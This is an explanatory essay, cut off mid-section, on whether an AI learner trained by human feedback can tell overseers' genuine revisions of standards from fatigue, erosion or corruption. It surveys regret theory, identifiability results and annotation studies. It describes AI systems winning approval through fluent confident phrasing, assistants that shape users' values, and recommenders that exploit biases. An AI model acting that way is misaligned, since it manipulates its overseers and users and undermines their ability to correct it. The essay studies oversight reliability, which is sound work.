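# Telling genuine revision of human standards apart from accumulated overseer error

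## What is the question, and why must a learner answer it?

Many AI systems learn how to behave from people's judgments of their outputs, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People grade or compare a system's answers, a training procedure adjusts the system towards what they approved, and the adjusted system writes new answers for the next round of grading. This cycle can run for months, during which the graders change. They learn things and think harder about what a good answer is, but they also get tired, grow used to what they see and give too much credit for an agreeable style. The learner receives all of these changes as a different pattern of grades, and must distinguish the ones it ought to follow from the ones it ought to ignore.

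The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "annotator drift" among the common sources of error in preference data, and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to counter it. This classification treats every change as an error, although the same chapter acknowledges that some tasks may have no single correct preference. The question to settle is whether a given change is an error.

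### A panel that changed its grades

A hypothetical panel of doctors grades an AI's answers to medical questions. Some answers are blunt ("your drinking is destroying your liver"), while others put the same advice more softly. The panel approves 60% of the blunt answers in week 1 and 80% in week 12. The type of question and the quality of the medical content don't change, so neither can explain the rise.

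The panel is invented, but arrangements like it are common. Axios reported in *ChatGPT unveils new health tool for doctors* (January 2026) that OpenAI had evaluated its health-care models through physician-led testing, and that over 40 million people used ChatGPT for health information every day. Becker's reported in *The health system-affiliated physicians advising OpenAI* that 260 physicians helped develop the company's consumer health product.

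At least four explanations fit the invented figures. The panel may have seen follow-up data showing that patients do better when the advice is blunt. It may have grown tired, so that by week 12 its members skim and approve a tone that a fresh reader would have questioned. It may have got used to bluntness because the system kept producing it. Or the system, which training rewards for approval, may have learned a fluent, confident phrasing that won the panel over without giving it any reason to think the advice was better. Two or three of these could be true at once.

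An *overseer* is a person or panel whose judgments train or correct a learning system. The overseer's *standard* is what it counts as good or acceptable. A *judgment* is its verdict on one answer, in which it may apply the standard well or badly. *Drift* is a lasting change in an overseer's judgments of comparable material, whatever the cause, so the move from 60% to 80% is drift in all four stories.

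A changed answer is not always drift, because a person may switch from one option to another and later switch back. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Each session had 60 such choices, and six cases came back twice per session and again in every later session. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answer to the same case about 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when the case involved more tradeoffs.

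*Fatigue* is a decline in care or attention caused by the work of judging itself. The rater's standard stays the same, but the rater applies it less well. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that such changes in a rater's state distort labels systematically, and that the distortion survives into the trained system. A similar pattern appears in a well-known set of image labels, for which each crowd worker labelled 200 pictures in a row. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) follows one worker who improved at first, stayed near-perfect for most of the session, slipped in the second half and then partly recovered. The researchers picked this worker for the shape of their accuracy curve, so the case is not typical, and accuracy alone does not prove tiredness. Any slip in this task is a mistake by definition because each picture has a fixed correct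 label, whereas there is no answer key for how blunt a doctor should be.

*Erosion* is a slow shift of the standard itself through habit, convenience or changed surroundings, without anyone deciding on it. If the panel's standard has eroded, a week's holiday will not bring the 60% back. *Manipulation* is a change of judgment through influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, follow the legal scholar Cass Sunstein in faulting manipulation for failing to engage people's capacity for reflective choice. On this definition, nobody has to intend manipulation. If graders prefer fluent wrong answers, another entry in the textbook's list, training on their approval will produce more such answers.

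A *legitimate revision* is a change of standard that the learner ought to follow, though people disagree about what makes a change legitimate. *Overseer error* occurs when the recorded judgments depart from the standard the learner ought to follow. Unlike the definitions of fatigue and erosion, both of these depend on what the learner ought to follow.

If the panel in the follow-up data example always wanted what is best for patients, then its deepest aim never changed, only its beliefs about bluntness. For similar reasons, Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, model preferences and beliefs about the world as separate variables. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, combine both, along with emotions, into a single "cognitive state". The difference matters less than it seems for a learner that must decide how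 to word tomorrow's answers, because either way, what the panel counts as an acceptable answer has changed and the week 1 rule is out of date.

### Two ways to be wrong

A learner that trusts the latest grades will be right if the panel learned something. If the panel was tired, that learner will copy the error and give patients harsher answers as a result. A learner that keeps to the week 1 grades avoids errors from fatigue, but if the follow-up data were real, it misses the revision, and patients keep getting advice that their doctors now know is worse.

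*The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of forum posts, describes a similar pair of dangers: AI systems could change people's values illegitimately or prevent legitimate changes. Carroll and colleagues give an example of each. Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant was trained to optimise for her future satisfaction, so it eases her worries about health instead, and she ends up eating badly and feeling content. Charlie uses a therapy chatbot that learned his preferences at the outset, when he endorsed some unhealthy patterns of thought. It keeps encouraging those patterns even though he was bound to question them later. Alice and Charlie are users, not graders, but a grader's standard can shift or get stuck in the same ways.

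A learner could make either mistake in the kidney study. Two groups, together 196 of the 404 participants, tended to rely on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went by. Mental fatigue may have led them to take shortcuts, which a system would learn if it copied their later choices. It is equally possible that they were working out what they cared about and that their early choices were provisional. Keswani and colleagues say that choices alone, even over several sessions, do not show why people changed, so they cannot settle which explanation is right. The participants were laypeople judging hypothetical cases over days, so the figures do not carry over to a medical panel.

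A learner can't avoid taking sides, because any rule for using the grades gives old and new ones some relative weight, and that weight is already a guess about what caused the rise in approval. Even pooling all twelve weeks involves such a guess. If the rise was steady, pooling yields an approval rate of about 70%, which would be right only by luck. Models trained only on old answers can also become less accurate over time. Keswani and colleagues trained models on participants' answers from one session, and for the participants whose choices were least stable, the models grew less accurate as later questions accumulated in three of the four tests.

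### What learning theory assumes

Online learning theory studies a learner who repeatedly makes choices and suffers a loss each time. It measures performance by *regret*, the learner's total loss minus the total loss of some benchmark. The benchmark for *static regret* is the best single choice, held fixed throughout, while for *dynamic regret* it is the best choice at each moment, so the learner has to keep up as the best choice changes.

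A simplified version of the panel shows how much static and dynamic regret can differ. Each week the system writes either gently or bluntly, and it loses one point if it picks the wrong style. Suppose that gentle answers are right in weeks 1 to 6 and blunt ones in weeks 7 to 12. A system that always writes gently loses six points. Always writing bluntly would also lose six, so the gentle system's static regret is zero. A benchmark that switches in week 7 loses nothing, so the gentle system's dynamic regret is six. Wang, Zhao and Zhou (2026), in *On the Relation Between Interval Regret and Dynamic Regret*, call a fixed benchmark overly restrictive for changing environments for this reason. There are also limits on how well a learner can follow a moving benchmark. For convex losses, the best possible guarantee on dynamic regret grows as √(T(1 + P)), where T is the number of rounds and P is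 the total distance the benchmark travels. If P grows in proportion to T, so does the bound, and it no longer ensures that average regret per round approaches zero.

*Corruption* is altered feedback that the learner should ignore because the true target did not move. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Ni and Lai (2026) start with a person's comparison of two behaviours, which produces a clean label that depends on a fixed true reward. An adversary sees each label and may flip it, up to C times in total. The learner sees only the resulting labels, but its regret is still measured by the true reward. The definition in *Online Learning to Rank under Corruption* (2025) has the same structure, applied to clicks on ranked lists. In the stripped-down panel, suppose the doctors start to grade bluntness higher in week 7 only because they are tired. A system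 that stays gentle then loses nothing, while one that follows the grades loses six points.

The two versions have identical grades but differ in a stipulation, made before the learning starts, about whether the target moved. Ni and Lai's learner even receives C, the upper limit on the number of flips, as an input. These assumptions are mathematically legitimate, but they take as given what the panel has to find out. Qian and Wei (2026) acknowledge in passing, in *Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously in Bandits with Deterministic Losses*, that a stable setting with some corruptions can look exactly the same as one that really changes.

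### How harmless errors add up

The essay *low stakes alignment* gives the best reason to hope that none of this matters much so long as each mistake is small. It assumes that no small number of decisions matters much and that developers can keep collecting data and retraining. When conditions change, the system behaves badly for a while and then adapts. The essay aims for a total shortfall, relative to an aligned system, of order ρk√T, where ρ is the largest loss a single decision can cause, k is the delay before new data take effect and T is the number of decisions. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per decision shrinks towards zero as T grows.

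The argument works only if there is a good objective to retrain on. Here the objective is the panel's judgments, so if those have shifted, retraining passes the shift on to the system. The essay itself warns that where people cannot understand what AI is doing, things can "deteriorate in a thousand tiny pieces".

Ordinary slips cancel because each one starts from the same standard, so a doctor who is too lenient on one answer is too strict on another. With erosion, the standard itself shifts. By week 5, the grades from weeks 1 to 4 have already made the system's answers blunter. The panel sees more bluntness, starts to find it normal, and approves a little more of it, which sets the starting point for week 6.

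The steps can be too small to notice. A rise of 20 points over eleven weekly steps is 1.8 points a step. If the panel grades 200 blunt answers a week, the difference between two neighbouring weeks has a standard error of about 4.6 points from chance alone. Somebody who compares each week with the one before will probably find nothing wrong, while a comparison of week 12 with week 1 shows a gap of more than four standard errors. If the week 1 standard was the right one and the shift is steady, the gap widens in proportion to time, so the accumulated loss grows roughly like T² rather than √T.

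Checking that the overseer and the system still agree does not help either, as a model in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) shows. Each simulated person has a personal assistant, which keeps updating its picture of the person's values at a rate λ and, through daily use, pulls the person back towards that picture with strength α. The person also adapts, at a rate w, to surroundings in which the most suitable values drift at a constant speed v. In the long run, the person lags behind those values by v(α + λ)/(λw). With the paper's default settings (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05), the lag is 40 time steps' worth of drift, against 20 for a person whom the assistant does not influence. But the gap between the person and the assistant settles at v/λ, which does not depend on α. A stronger pull therefore leaves both further behind without widening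 the gap between them. Tomašev and colleagues call the resulting state, in which people keep relying on an assistant because it matches them, a trust trap.

These results come from equations and simulations, not observations of people, and the model assumes there is a best set of values to lag behind. The harm in the model is that values stop being revised, whereas the harm with the eroding panel is that the learner follows the panel's errors. In both cases, agreement is no evidence that things are going well when each party has been shaping the other. Kanwal and Tran similarly argue that a system that satisfies people's expressed preferences may be respecting them, or may have shaped what they want.

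### What happened, and what ought to count

Calling the panel's change legitimate involves both a descriptive claim and a normative one. The descriptive claim is about the facts, such as whether the doctors read the follow-up data, how long they had been grading, and what they would have approved if they had never seen the system's confident phrasing. The normative claim is about what should count as legitimate, given those facts.

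In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob now wants never to see them, but if exposure made him a believer, he would always want to see them. No course of action is best by both his present preferences and those he would have as a believer. Most readers side with his present preferences. Yet a different story with the same mathematical structure and numbers can make the influence seem desirable. The formal description therefore doesn't determine which preferences should have authority.

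The same goes for a panel that has got used to bluntness. Suppose we know the whole history, including when each doctor stopped being uncomfortable with blunt answers. One colleague says that the early discomfort was squeamishness, and that familiarity cured it. Another says that the doctors can no longer tell how a blunt answer sounds to a frightened patient. They agree on every fact about the panel. An argument about what doctors owe to patients, or about whose comfort the standard was supposed to protect, might change their minds. But it wouldn't help anyone find out whether the panel was tired in week 12, which takes records of working hours or response times, or a second grading by rested doctors.

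## Can the record of judgments alone show why they changed?

A learner that has only the grades cannot find out why they changed, however many it collects, because each grade adds together two quantities that the learner never sees apart. Write y_t(x) for the panel's recorded judgment of answer x in week t, and split it into three parts:

y_t(x) = s_t(x) + b_t(x) + noise

The term s_t(x) is the judgment that follows from the standard the learner ought to follow in week t. The term b_t(x) is overseer error from any source. If the panel's own standard has eroded and the learner ought not to follow it, the shift belongs in b. The noise is chance variation in single verdicts, which averages to zero. For yes-or-no grades, s + b can be read as an approval rate. For the doctors and their blunt answers, it rose from 0.60 in week 1 to 0.80 in week 12.

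### Two histories with the same grades

Let m_t(x) = s_t(x) + b_t(x), the level around which the grades vary. In one possible history, the panel revised its standard and made no systematic errors, so s_t(x) equals m_t(x) every week and b_t(x) stays at zero. In another, the right standard never changed after week 1, so s_t(x) equals m_1(x) and the error b_t(x) equals m_t(x) − m_1(x). Both histories give the same m_t(x) for every answer in every week, so if the noise is also the same, any given set of grades is equally probable under both.

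By Bayes' rule, the odds of revision over error after seeing the grades are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of those grades given revision divided by their probability given error. That ratio is 1, so somebody who initially thought revision was twice as likely as error should still think so after 2,400 grades or 2.4 million. More grades give a more precise estimate of m_t(x), so they can establish that approval rose, but they don't show how m_t(x) divides into s and b. Choosing which answers to send to the panel doesn't help either, because the histories give the same m_t(x) for every x.

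Other histories fit the same record. Half of the rise might be revision and half error. Or the right approval rate might have been 80% from the start, and the doctors' rate might have been 20 points too low in week 1 because they were squeamish, then risen as their squeamishness faded. We therefore can't assume that the week 1 judgments were free of error and measure later changes against them.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves a similar result about disagreement at a single time. In its example, anonymous raters must choose between two answers, and they split evenly. Every rater might be undecided in the same way and answer at random. Half might firmly prefer one answer and half the other. Or none might have a preference, and each picks an answer only because the form requires one. All three cases produce the same 50–50 split, but they call for different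 responses from a designer. The paper shows that any test using only such data to tell two of these cases apart will be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

The proof also applies to the panel. A test based only on the grades must return "revision" with the same probability q in both histories, since the grades have the same distribution in both. It is wrong with probability 1 − q if the change was a revision and q if it was an error. These can't both be below one half, so no such test can do better than a coin toss in both cases.

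### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

The additive formula is one way to separate what people want from the mistakes they make. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that a much more general model has the same problem. The model describes a person by a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and blunders. The resulting behaviour is a policy π, a rule that gives the person's action in every situation. An observer sees π and wants to know R.

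Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner maps R to π. They prove it in one line by choosing the planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. They assume an observer who already knows the whole policy, so watching the person for longer would add nothing. The result also covers people who change, because the description of a situation can include everything that happened before it. For the panel, R is the right standard, the planner is the way the doctors apply or misapply it, and π is the grades.

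When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Three absurd explanations are among the simplest by this measure: that the person wants nothing and acts by a fixed rule, that the person wants exactly what they do at every moment and never makes a mistake, and that the person wants the opposite of everything they do and fails every time. A short piece of code can build each of these from the person's policy, π. Any sensible explanation also has a counterpart, about as simple, in which the signs of both the planner and the reward function are reversed.

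An explanation that most people would accept takes more code, because it must include how strong each bias is. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on what people will pay, and ask why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Their argument that sensible explanations are longer is informal, and they state the conclusion as a conjecture. Program length also depends on the programming language. The mirror image argument is firmer because it requires only a language in which a sign change takes little code.

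The two histories of the panel are even more clearly tied for simplicity. A program that writes out either history has to contain the path of the approval rate, and a line or two of code turns one history into the other by subtracting the starting value. The programs' lengths therefore differ by at most a small constant, which doesn't grow as the grades accumulate. Treating zero error as the simplest hypothesis would break the tie only by adopting the absurd explanation that people never make mistakes, and every change would then count as a revision, even when half the panel is asleep.

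### What the tie costs

A learner still has to act without knowing why the judgments changed, and a small example shows how to calculate the resulting loss. In each of 1,000 rounds, a system writes in style A or style B. Raters prefer A with probability 0.7 for the first 500 rounds, and B with probability 0.7 for the last 500. The less favoured style wins approval with probability 0.3 instead of 0.7, so each wrong choice loses 0.4. Whether the change is a genuine revision or accumulated error, A is right in the first half, and all the learners below choose it there.

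| What the learner does after round 500 | Loss if the change was a revision | Loss if it was error |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to B after 25 rounds | 10 | 190 |
| Switches to B after 250 rounds | 100 | 100 |
| Tosses a coin every round (average) | 100 | 100 |
| Never switches | 200 | 0 |

Each row adds up to 200, as it would for any learner. Let N be the number of rounds in the second half in which the learner writes in style B. If the change was a revision, B is right, and the learner loses 0.4 in each of the other 500 − N rounds, or 0.4(500 − N) in total. If the change was error, A is still right, and the learner loses 0.4 in each of the N rounds, or 0.4N in total. The learner sees the same records in both cases, so it makes the same choices and N is the same. The two losses therefore add up to 0.4 × 500 = 200. If the learner randomises, the same holds with N as an average.

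Every learner's losses after round 500 on the two readings add up to 200, so at least one of them must be 100 or more. Mistakes in the first half add to both losses. The proof doesn't depend on how the learner decides, so a cleverer algorithm or a bigger model can't avoid this result. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem by Everitt and colleagues with the same proportion. For any policy an agent follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the worst possible loss, which here is 200 after round 500.

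With T rounds and a change halfway, the two losses add up to 0.2T, so at least one of them is 0.1T or more. On that reading, the learner's average loss is at least 0.1 per round, however large T is. A designer who thinks revision is more likely will prefer to switch early, and one who thinks error is more likely will prefer to wait, but they must get those probabilities from a source other than the grades.

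### How learning theory chooses its benchmark

Learning theorists have proved that learners can cope with changing environments and with corrupted feedback. These guarantees are consistent with the result above because each one applies to only one of the two losses.

In changing environments, theorists measure a learner's performance by dynamic regret, the total expected reward it loses compared with making the best choice in every round. Wei and Luo showed in 2021 that a learner can keep dynamic regret over T rounds to the order of √T + B^(1/3) T^(2/3), where B is the total change in expected rewards, without knowing B in advance.

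The standard model of corrupted feedback comes from Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*. In the "bandit" problems they study, a learner repeatedly picks one of K options and sees only that option's reward. Each option has a fixed distribution of rewards, but an adversary may alter the rewards in every round. C is the sum over all rounds of the largest alteration in each. Their bound limits regret, the reward lost by not always picking the best option, and in it C multiplies the regret from ordinary learning. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) instead adds a term of order KC. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) extends this kind of guarantee to learners whose actions also affect what situation they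 face next. Its bound is of order √T + C, where T is the number of rounds and other quantities are omitted, and the learner need not know C.

B and C give very different values for the same record. The approval rate changes once in the 1,000 rounds, by 0.4. Treating this as a change in the environment gives B = 0.4, while treating it as corruption counts it again in each of the 500 remaining rounds, so C is 200 on average. For comparison, suppose the raters reverse their preference for only 20 rounds and then go back. The table ignores constants and logarithms, so only the relative sizes are meaningful.

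| Record | As a changing environment | As corrupted feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting reversal after round 500 | B = 0.4, bound about 105 | C = 200, bound about 232 |
| Reversal for 20 rounds, then recovery | B = 0.8, bound about 124 | C = 8, bound about 40 |

Guarantees against corruption are therefore useful for short lapses but nearly useless for lasting ones. If the reversal comes halfway through a longer run, C grows as 0.2T and the bound grows in proportion to T, as the result above requires. The algorithm by Gupta and colleagues works in periods that become steadily longer, estimates the options afresh from the latest period, and never drops one for good, so it will follow the raters if their error lasts long enough. Its guarantee still holds because the KC term is large enough to cover the resulting loss, which means a learner can be "robust to corruption" and still follow a panel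 whose standard has eroded.

The decision about what to count is sometimes visible in the examples. Lykouris and colleagues list click fraud and fake reviews as corruption, along with building work next door that makes a restaurant less pleasant for a while. The restaurant really is less pleasant during the work, and a diner would want a recommendation system to take that into account. Somebody who wants to know how good the restaurant normally is would find the poor reviews from those weeks a distraction, though neither person has misread them.

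Researchers who agree that a change is corruption may still compute regret differently. Lykouris and colleagues use the rewards after alteration, whereas Gupta and colleagues use the true averages. Suppose the raters' change was error in the case of the learner that switched to B after 25 rounds. Under the altered rewards, a learner that kept to either style throughout would earn 500 on average, and the one that switched earns 690, so its regret is −190. Under the true averages, its regret is +190. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (2025) includes a conversion between the two definitions, in which the difference is of order C.

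Some recent work makes the choice in its equations. Zhao and Tan (2026), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits*, describe a varying target as θ_t = θ + c_t, a fixed part plus corruption, which is the panel's formula with s held constant. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) measures the variation in a set of constraints by its distance from a "fictitious uncorrupted" set, which nobody observes. *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions* (2026) instead aims to follow the drift over the whole period, but it divides time into blocks and treats drift within a block as an error in the model.

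Zhao and Tan study learners that do well both when losses follow a fixed pattern and when they vary arbitrarily, without being told which to expect. Early algorithms of this type ran statistical tests and switched methods when the pattern broke. These tests can detect a change but can't determine whether it should be followed, and in both settings the learner is measured against the best fixed action.

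### When the target moves and the feedback is corrupt

A panel may revise its standard and get tired in the same twelve weeks, so the most relevant guarantees are those that allow for both. Each of these guarantees requires information that the panel's grades don't contain.

Gajane (2023), in *Local Differential Privacy for Sequential Decision Making in a Changing Environment*, studies rewards that change abruptly at unknown times, while the learner sees only a distorted version of them. The distortion is added deliberately to protect users' privacy, so the learner can know the function that links the average true reward to the average feedback. Suppose a privacy mechanism flips each rater's answer with probability 0.1. A true preference of x is then recorded, on average, as 0.1 + 0.8x. If the recorded average falls from 0.7 to 0.3, the learner can infer that the raters' true preference fell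 from 0.75 to 0.25. Gajane also lets the distortion vary over time, provided that the learner always knows the current version. Nobody has such a function for a tired doctor, and anyone who had it would already know b.

Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, do not need a known link. In their model, the true rewards can change every round, and an adversary can alter the observed reward after seeing the learner's choice. The learner knows only C, an upper limit on the total alteration. With K options, each described by d numbers, their algorithm keeps regret on the true rewards over T rounds to the order of √(dT log K) + dC, ignoring some logarithmic factors.

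Such a limit can decide between the two readings if it is low enough. In the 1,000 rounds, the gap between old and new approval adds up to 0.4 × 500 = 200. If total error cannot exceed 50, it cannot account for this gap, so the standard must have moved. A limit of 200 or more is consistent with both readings. The conclusion depends on the limit, so there must be a reason to believe the limit holds. Di and Gu's benchmark is also still the best fixed action, so a learner that never switches has zero regret by this measure even if the change was a revision.

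### Faked and hidden changes

The discussion so far has assumed that the learner knows when and by how much the average judgment moved. If some of the judgments are bad, this too becomes uncertain. Statisticians call the moment at which an average shifts a change point. In *Adversarially Robust Change Point Detection*, Li and Yu (2021) let an adversary replace each observation in a series, with probability up to ε, with one of its choosing. They tried this on daily air pollution figures from Beijing. An existing method designed to resist outliers found two change points in the original data. After contamination, it missed both and reported only the fake one the adversary had created. Li and Yu's own method found the same two change points in both versions.

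In the doctors' panel, a small share of bad grades is enough to create a false rise in the approval rate or hide a real one. Suppose the right approval rate is 75% throughout and one grade in five is bad. If all the bad grades are rejections in week 1 and approvals in week 12, the recorded rate rises from 60% (0.8 × 75%) to 80% (60% + 20%), entirely because of the bad grades. Now suppose the right rate rose from 60% to 80% and one grade in six is bad. If all the bad grades are approvals in week 1 and rejections in week 12, the recorded rate is about 67% in both weeks.

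Li and Yu also showed that no method can reliably locate the changes if κ/σ falls below the order of √max(ε, log(n)/L), where κ is the smallest jump, σ the spread of the uncontaminated data, n the number of observations and L the shortest stretch between changes. Collecting more data lengthens the stretches and so reduces log(n)/L, but it doesn't reduce ε, so past a certain point only cleaner data help.

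Li and Yu assume that ε is below one half because the method needs a majority of judgments to be uncontaminated. This assumption suits a panel with a few careless members or some hacked accounts, but erosion violates it by shifting every judgment a little. The method would then correctly report a genuine change point, since the typical judgment did change, but it would report the same thing if the whole panel had revised its standard for good reason.

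### What the shape of a change can reveal

One objection is that revision and accumulated error may fit the grades equally well without being equally plausible. On this view, a sudden jump in the grades points to revision, which happens on a particular day, when somebody reads a study or the panel meets. A slow slope points to erosion of standards, and a repeating pattern points to fatigue, which builds up over a session and goes away with rest.

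The objection is right that the shape of a change can count as evidence, but only under assumptions about how revision and error each behave, which the record can't confirm. Suppose an analyst expects 60% of revisions but only 20% of errors to be abrupt. An abrupt change then triples the analyst's odds that the cause was revision. A second analyst, who expects 30% of each to be abrupt, learns nothing about the cause from the same change. Finding out which analyst is right requires past changes whose causes are known by other means.

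Image labelling offers a few such cases, since a fall in accuracy there can't be a revision. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* looked at 2,571 labellers and found 18 whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points from the first hundred pictures to the second. It picked three people to base its simulations on. One changed abruptly, while the other two changed more gradually and passed the attention checks. Three hand-picked cases can't show how common each pattern is, but they do show that error can develop either abruptly or gradually.

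Genuine revision can also be gradual. Doctors who see follow-up results one patient at a time will change their standard slowly, along a curve that looks just like erosion. An abrupt change may mean only that a software update swapped the "approve" and "reject" buttons. Cycles are also an unreliable guide, because the right advice about a cough may depend on whether it is flu season. In the kidney-allocation study, a gradual move towards using fewer facts was consistent with both shortcuts caused by fatigue and views becoming settled.

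The shape of a change over time is most useful to someone who knows a lot about the mechanism. If a panel of doctors approves more every afternoon and drops back every morning, a manager has good reason to suspect tiredness if she knows that the panel grades from nine to five and that no new research reaches it during the day. Most of that reasoning rests on the timetable and on what the doctors read, rather than on the record of judgments.

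### What breaks the tie

To separate s from b, a designer needs evidence that bears more on one than on the other. Sometimes a better rating form is enough. Saravanan and colleagues show that when raters split evenly, letting people abstain reveals how many have no preference, and asking the same person twice reveals how much of the disagreement is stable. In their simulations, a rule that used 512 forced choices per question did little better than chance at picking the right response to disagreement. Adding a few dozen repeated questions and answers with the option to abstain made it reliable. But the simulated data satisfied the theorem's assumptions, including that a person's underlying type stays the same between the two answers, which is in doubt when a panel drifts.

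Other side information comes from outside the grades, such as response times, work schedules or a log of what the panel read. It is useful only to the extent that the different histories would lead to different data. For instance, if doctors would take less time per answer by week 12 whether they had revised their standard or grown tired, a fall in response times doesn't favour either explanation.

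An intervention changes one of the terms on purpose. Suppose the doctors take a week off after week 12 and then approve 65% of comparable blunt answers, instead of 80%. If rest removes tiredness and leaves the standard alone, tiredness accounts for 15 points of the 20-point rise, and the other 5 remain unexplained. But rest might not leave the standard alone, because a doctor could spend the week thinking about bluntness and decide that the early grades were right. The grades after the break can't rule this out, although a conversation with the doctor might.

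A good model of b also creates a risk. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) simulated video recommendation systems that tried to get users to watch a video to the end. A system that knew both the users' preferences and their weaknesses succeeded about 77% of the time, compared with about 46% for one that chose the video each user would most enjoy. The users were worse off with the more successful system than if they had done something else. Similarly, a learner that can predict what makes a panel approve an answer for bad reasons has also learned how to get such approval. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is better for a system to learn people's values directly than to learn their biases first and deduce the values from behaviour.

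The last kind of tie-breaker is a normative premise, a claim about what should count as a person's standard or as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must already share many such premises, because they often agree about when somebody is acting irrationally and could not have reached that agreement from observation alone. Gorman and Armstrong compare these premises to the labelled examples that a partly supervised learner needs. Their premises include that moral values take priority over matters of taste, and that unconscious prejudices aren't part of what a person really wants. For the panel, one premise might be that a doctor's rested judgment outranks a tired one. Hardly anyone would object to that, but it is still a premise that the grades don't contain.

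Premises of this kind are easy to overlook when they are built into a method. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined 44 cases in which the same person had given clearly different scores to an identical exchange with an AI. One person had rated "Hello" and its friendly reply at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Sorting the cases largely by content, they attributed 25 to the absence of any real preference, 14 to preferences made up on the spot and 4 to faults in the measurement. They counted only one as a genuine preference, though not yet a settled one.

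This is surely right for a greeting. But the scheme has no category for people who reconsidered and changed their minds, and it treats stability over time as a mark of a real preference. Ghafouri and colleagues also report a neutral AI answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which one person scored once at 87 and once at 54. They suggest that the answer seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other, and they class the preference as made up on the spot. Two scores can't rule out that this person had come to think less of neutral answers in the meantime and would have given a good reason if asked.

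## Do fatigue and slow erosion leave marks of their own?

Fatigue often leaves traces besides a change in approval, the clearest being lower accuracy on easy items. Slow erosion of a standard is harder to recognise because it can change the grades in exactly the same way as a revision made for good reason.

Researchers usually look for five signs that a rater is tired: giving the same label many times in a row, answering faster, failing attention checks (planted questions with an obvious answer), agreeing less with other raters, and getting worse over a session. Grading software can easily record all of these, but most can also appear in a rater who is working well.

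### A labelling project that lost its agreement

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, looked for several of these signs in one project. Three students, all native speakers of Setswana, labelled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After a short training round, they worked through seven batches of 500, and the software logged the time of every label.

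The researchers measured agreement with a version of kappa, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than if they labelled at random. It fell from 0.92 in batch 1 to 0.60 in batch 7, with the sharpest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, between batches 4 and 5. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 labels in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches. Two of the three students showed this growth consistently, and they also produced more runs of five or more from batch 5 onwards. Agreement was only slightly lower on longer tweets than on short ones, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the decline. Abdulmumin and colleagues conclude that the students had become less engaged.

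Labeling speed did not fit this account. The typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 by batch 6, but most of the drop came between batches 1 and 2, when agreement held steady. The students also spent about as long on tweets they disagreed about as on the others. People get faster with practice, so fast answers are weak evidence of tiredness.

The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 for the 901 tweets that all three labelled within a minute, and 0.65 for the 2,148 that they labelled more than a day apart. The average gap was under a day in the first two batches and over 20 days in the last. Abdulmumin and colleagues compared the dates with the university calendar and found that batch 5 coincided with tests and deadlines, while batch 7 ran up to the end of the semester. The students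 may have fitted the work around their exams. If so, their attention fell, but not from fatigue caused by the judging itself.

These figures can't separate the effect of the gap from everything else that changed between March and May, because the early batches had both the short gaps and the high agreement. A kappa of 0.98 is also suspiciously high for a task where "negative" and "neutral" are hard to tell apart. The students were supposed to work independently, but those who labeled the same tweet in the same minute may have been working together.

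The longer runs could also have an innocent cause, which is a change in how often each label is used. If a rater judges each tweet on its own and the tweets arrive in random order, the average run length is about 1/(1 − Σp²), where p is each label's share of the total. Three equally common labels give an average run of 1.5. If 55% of tweets are labeled neutral, 35% negative and 10% positive, the average is 1.77. Such a shift could produce most of the observed growth, whether the mix of tweets changed or a student came to think, perhaps rightly, that more of them were neutral. An analyst can check for this by shuffling each rater's labels within a batch. If the original runs are longer than the shuffled ones, this suggests that one label influenced the next, unless similar tweets happened to arrive together.

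Agreement can also fall during a genuine revision. If two of the doctors on the panel read the follow-up data on blunt advice in week 6 and the others read it in week 10, the panel will disagree more for a month and then agree again, even though nobody was careless.

### Accuracy within a session

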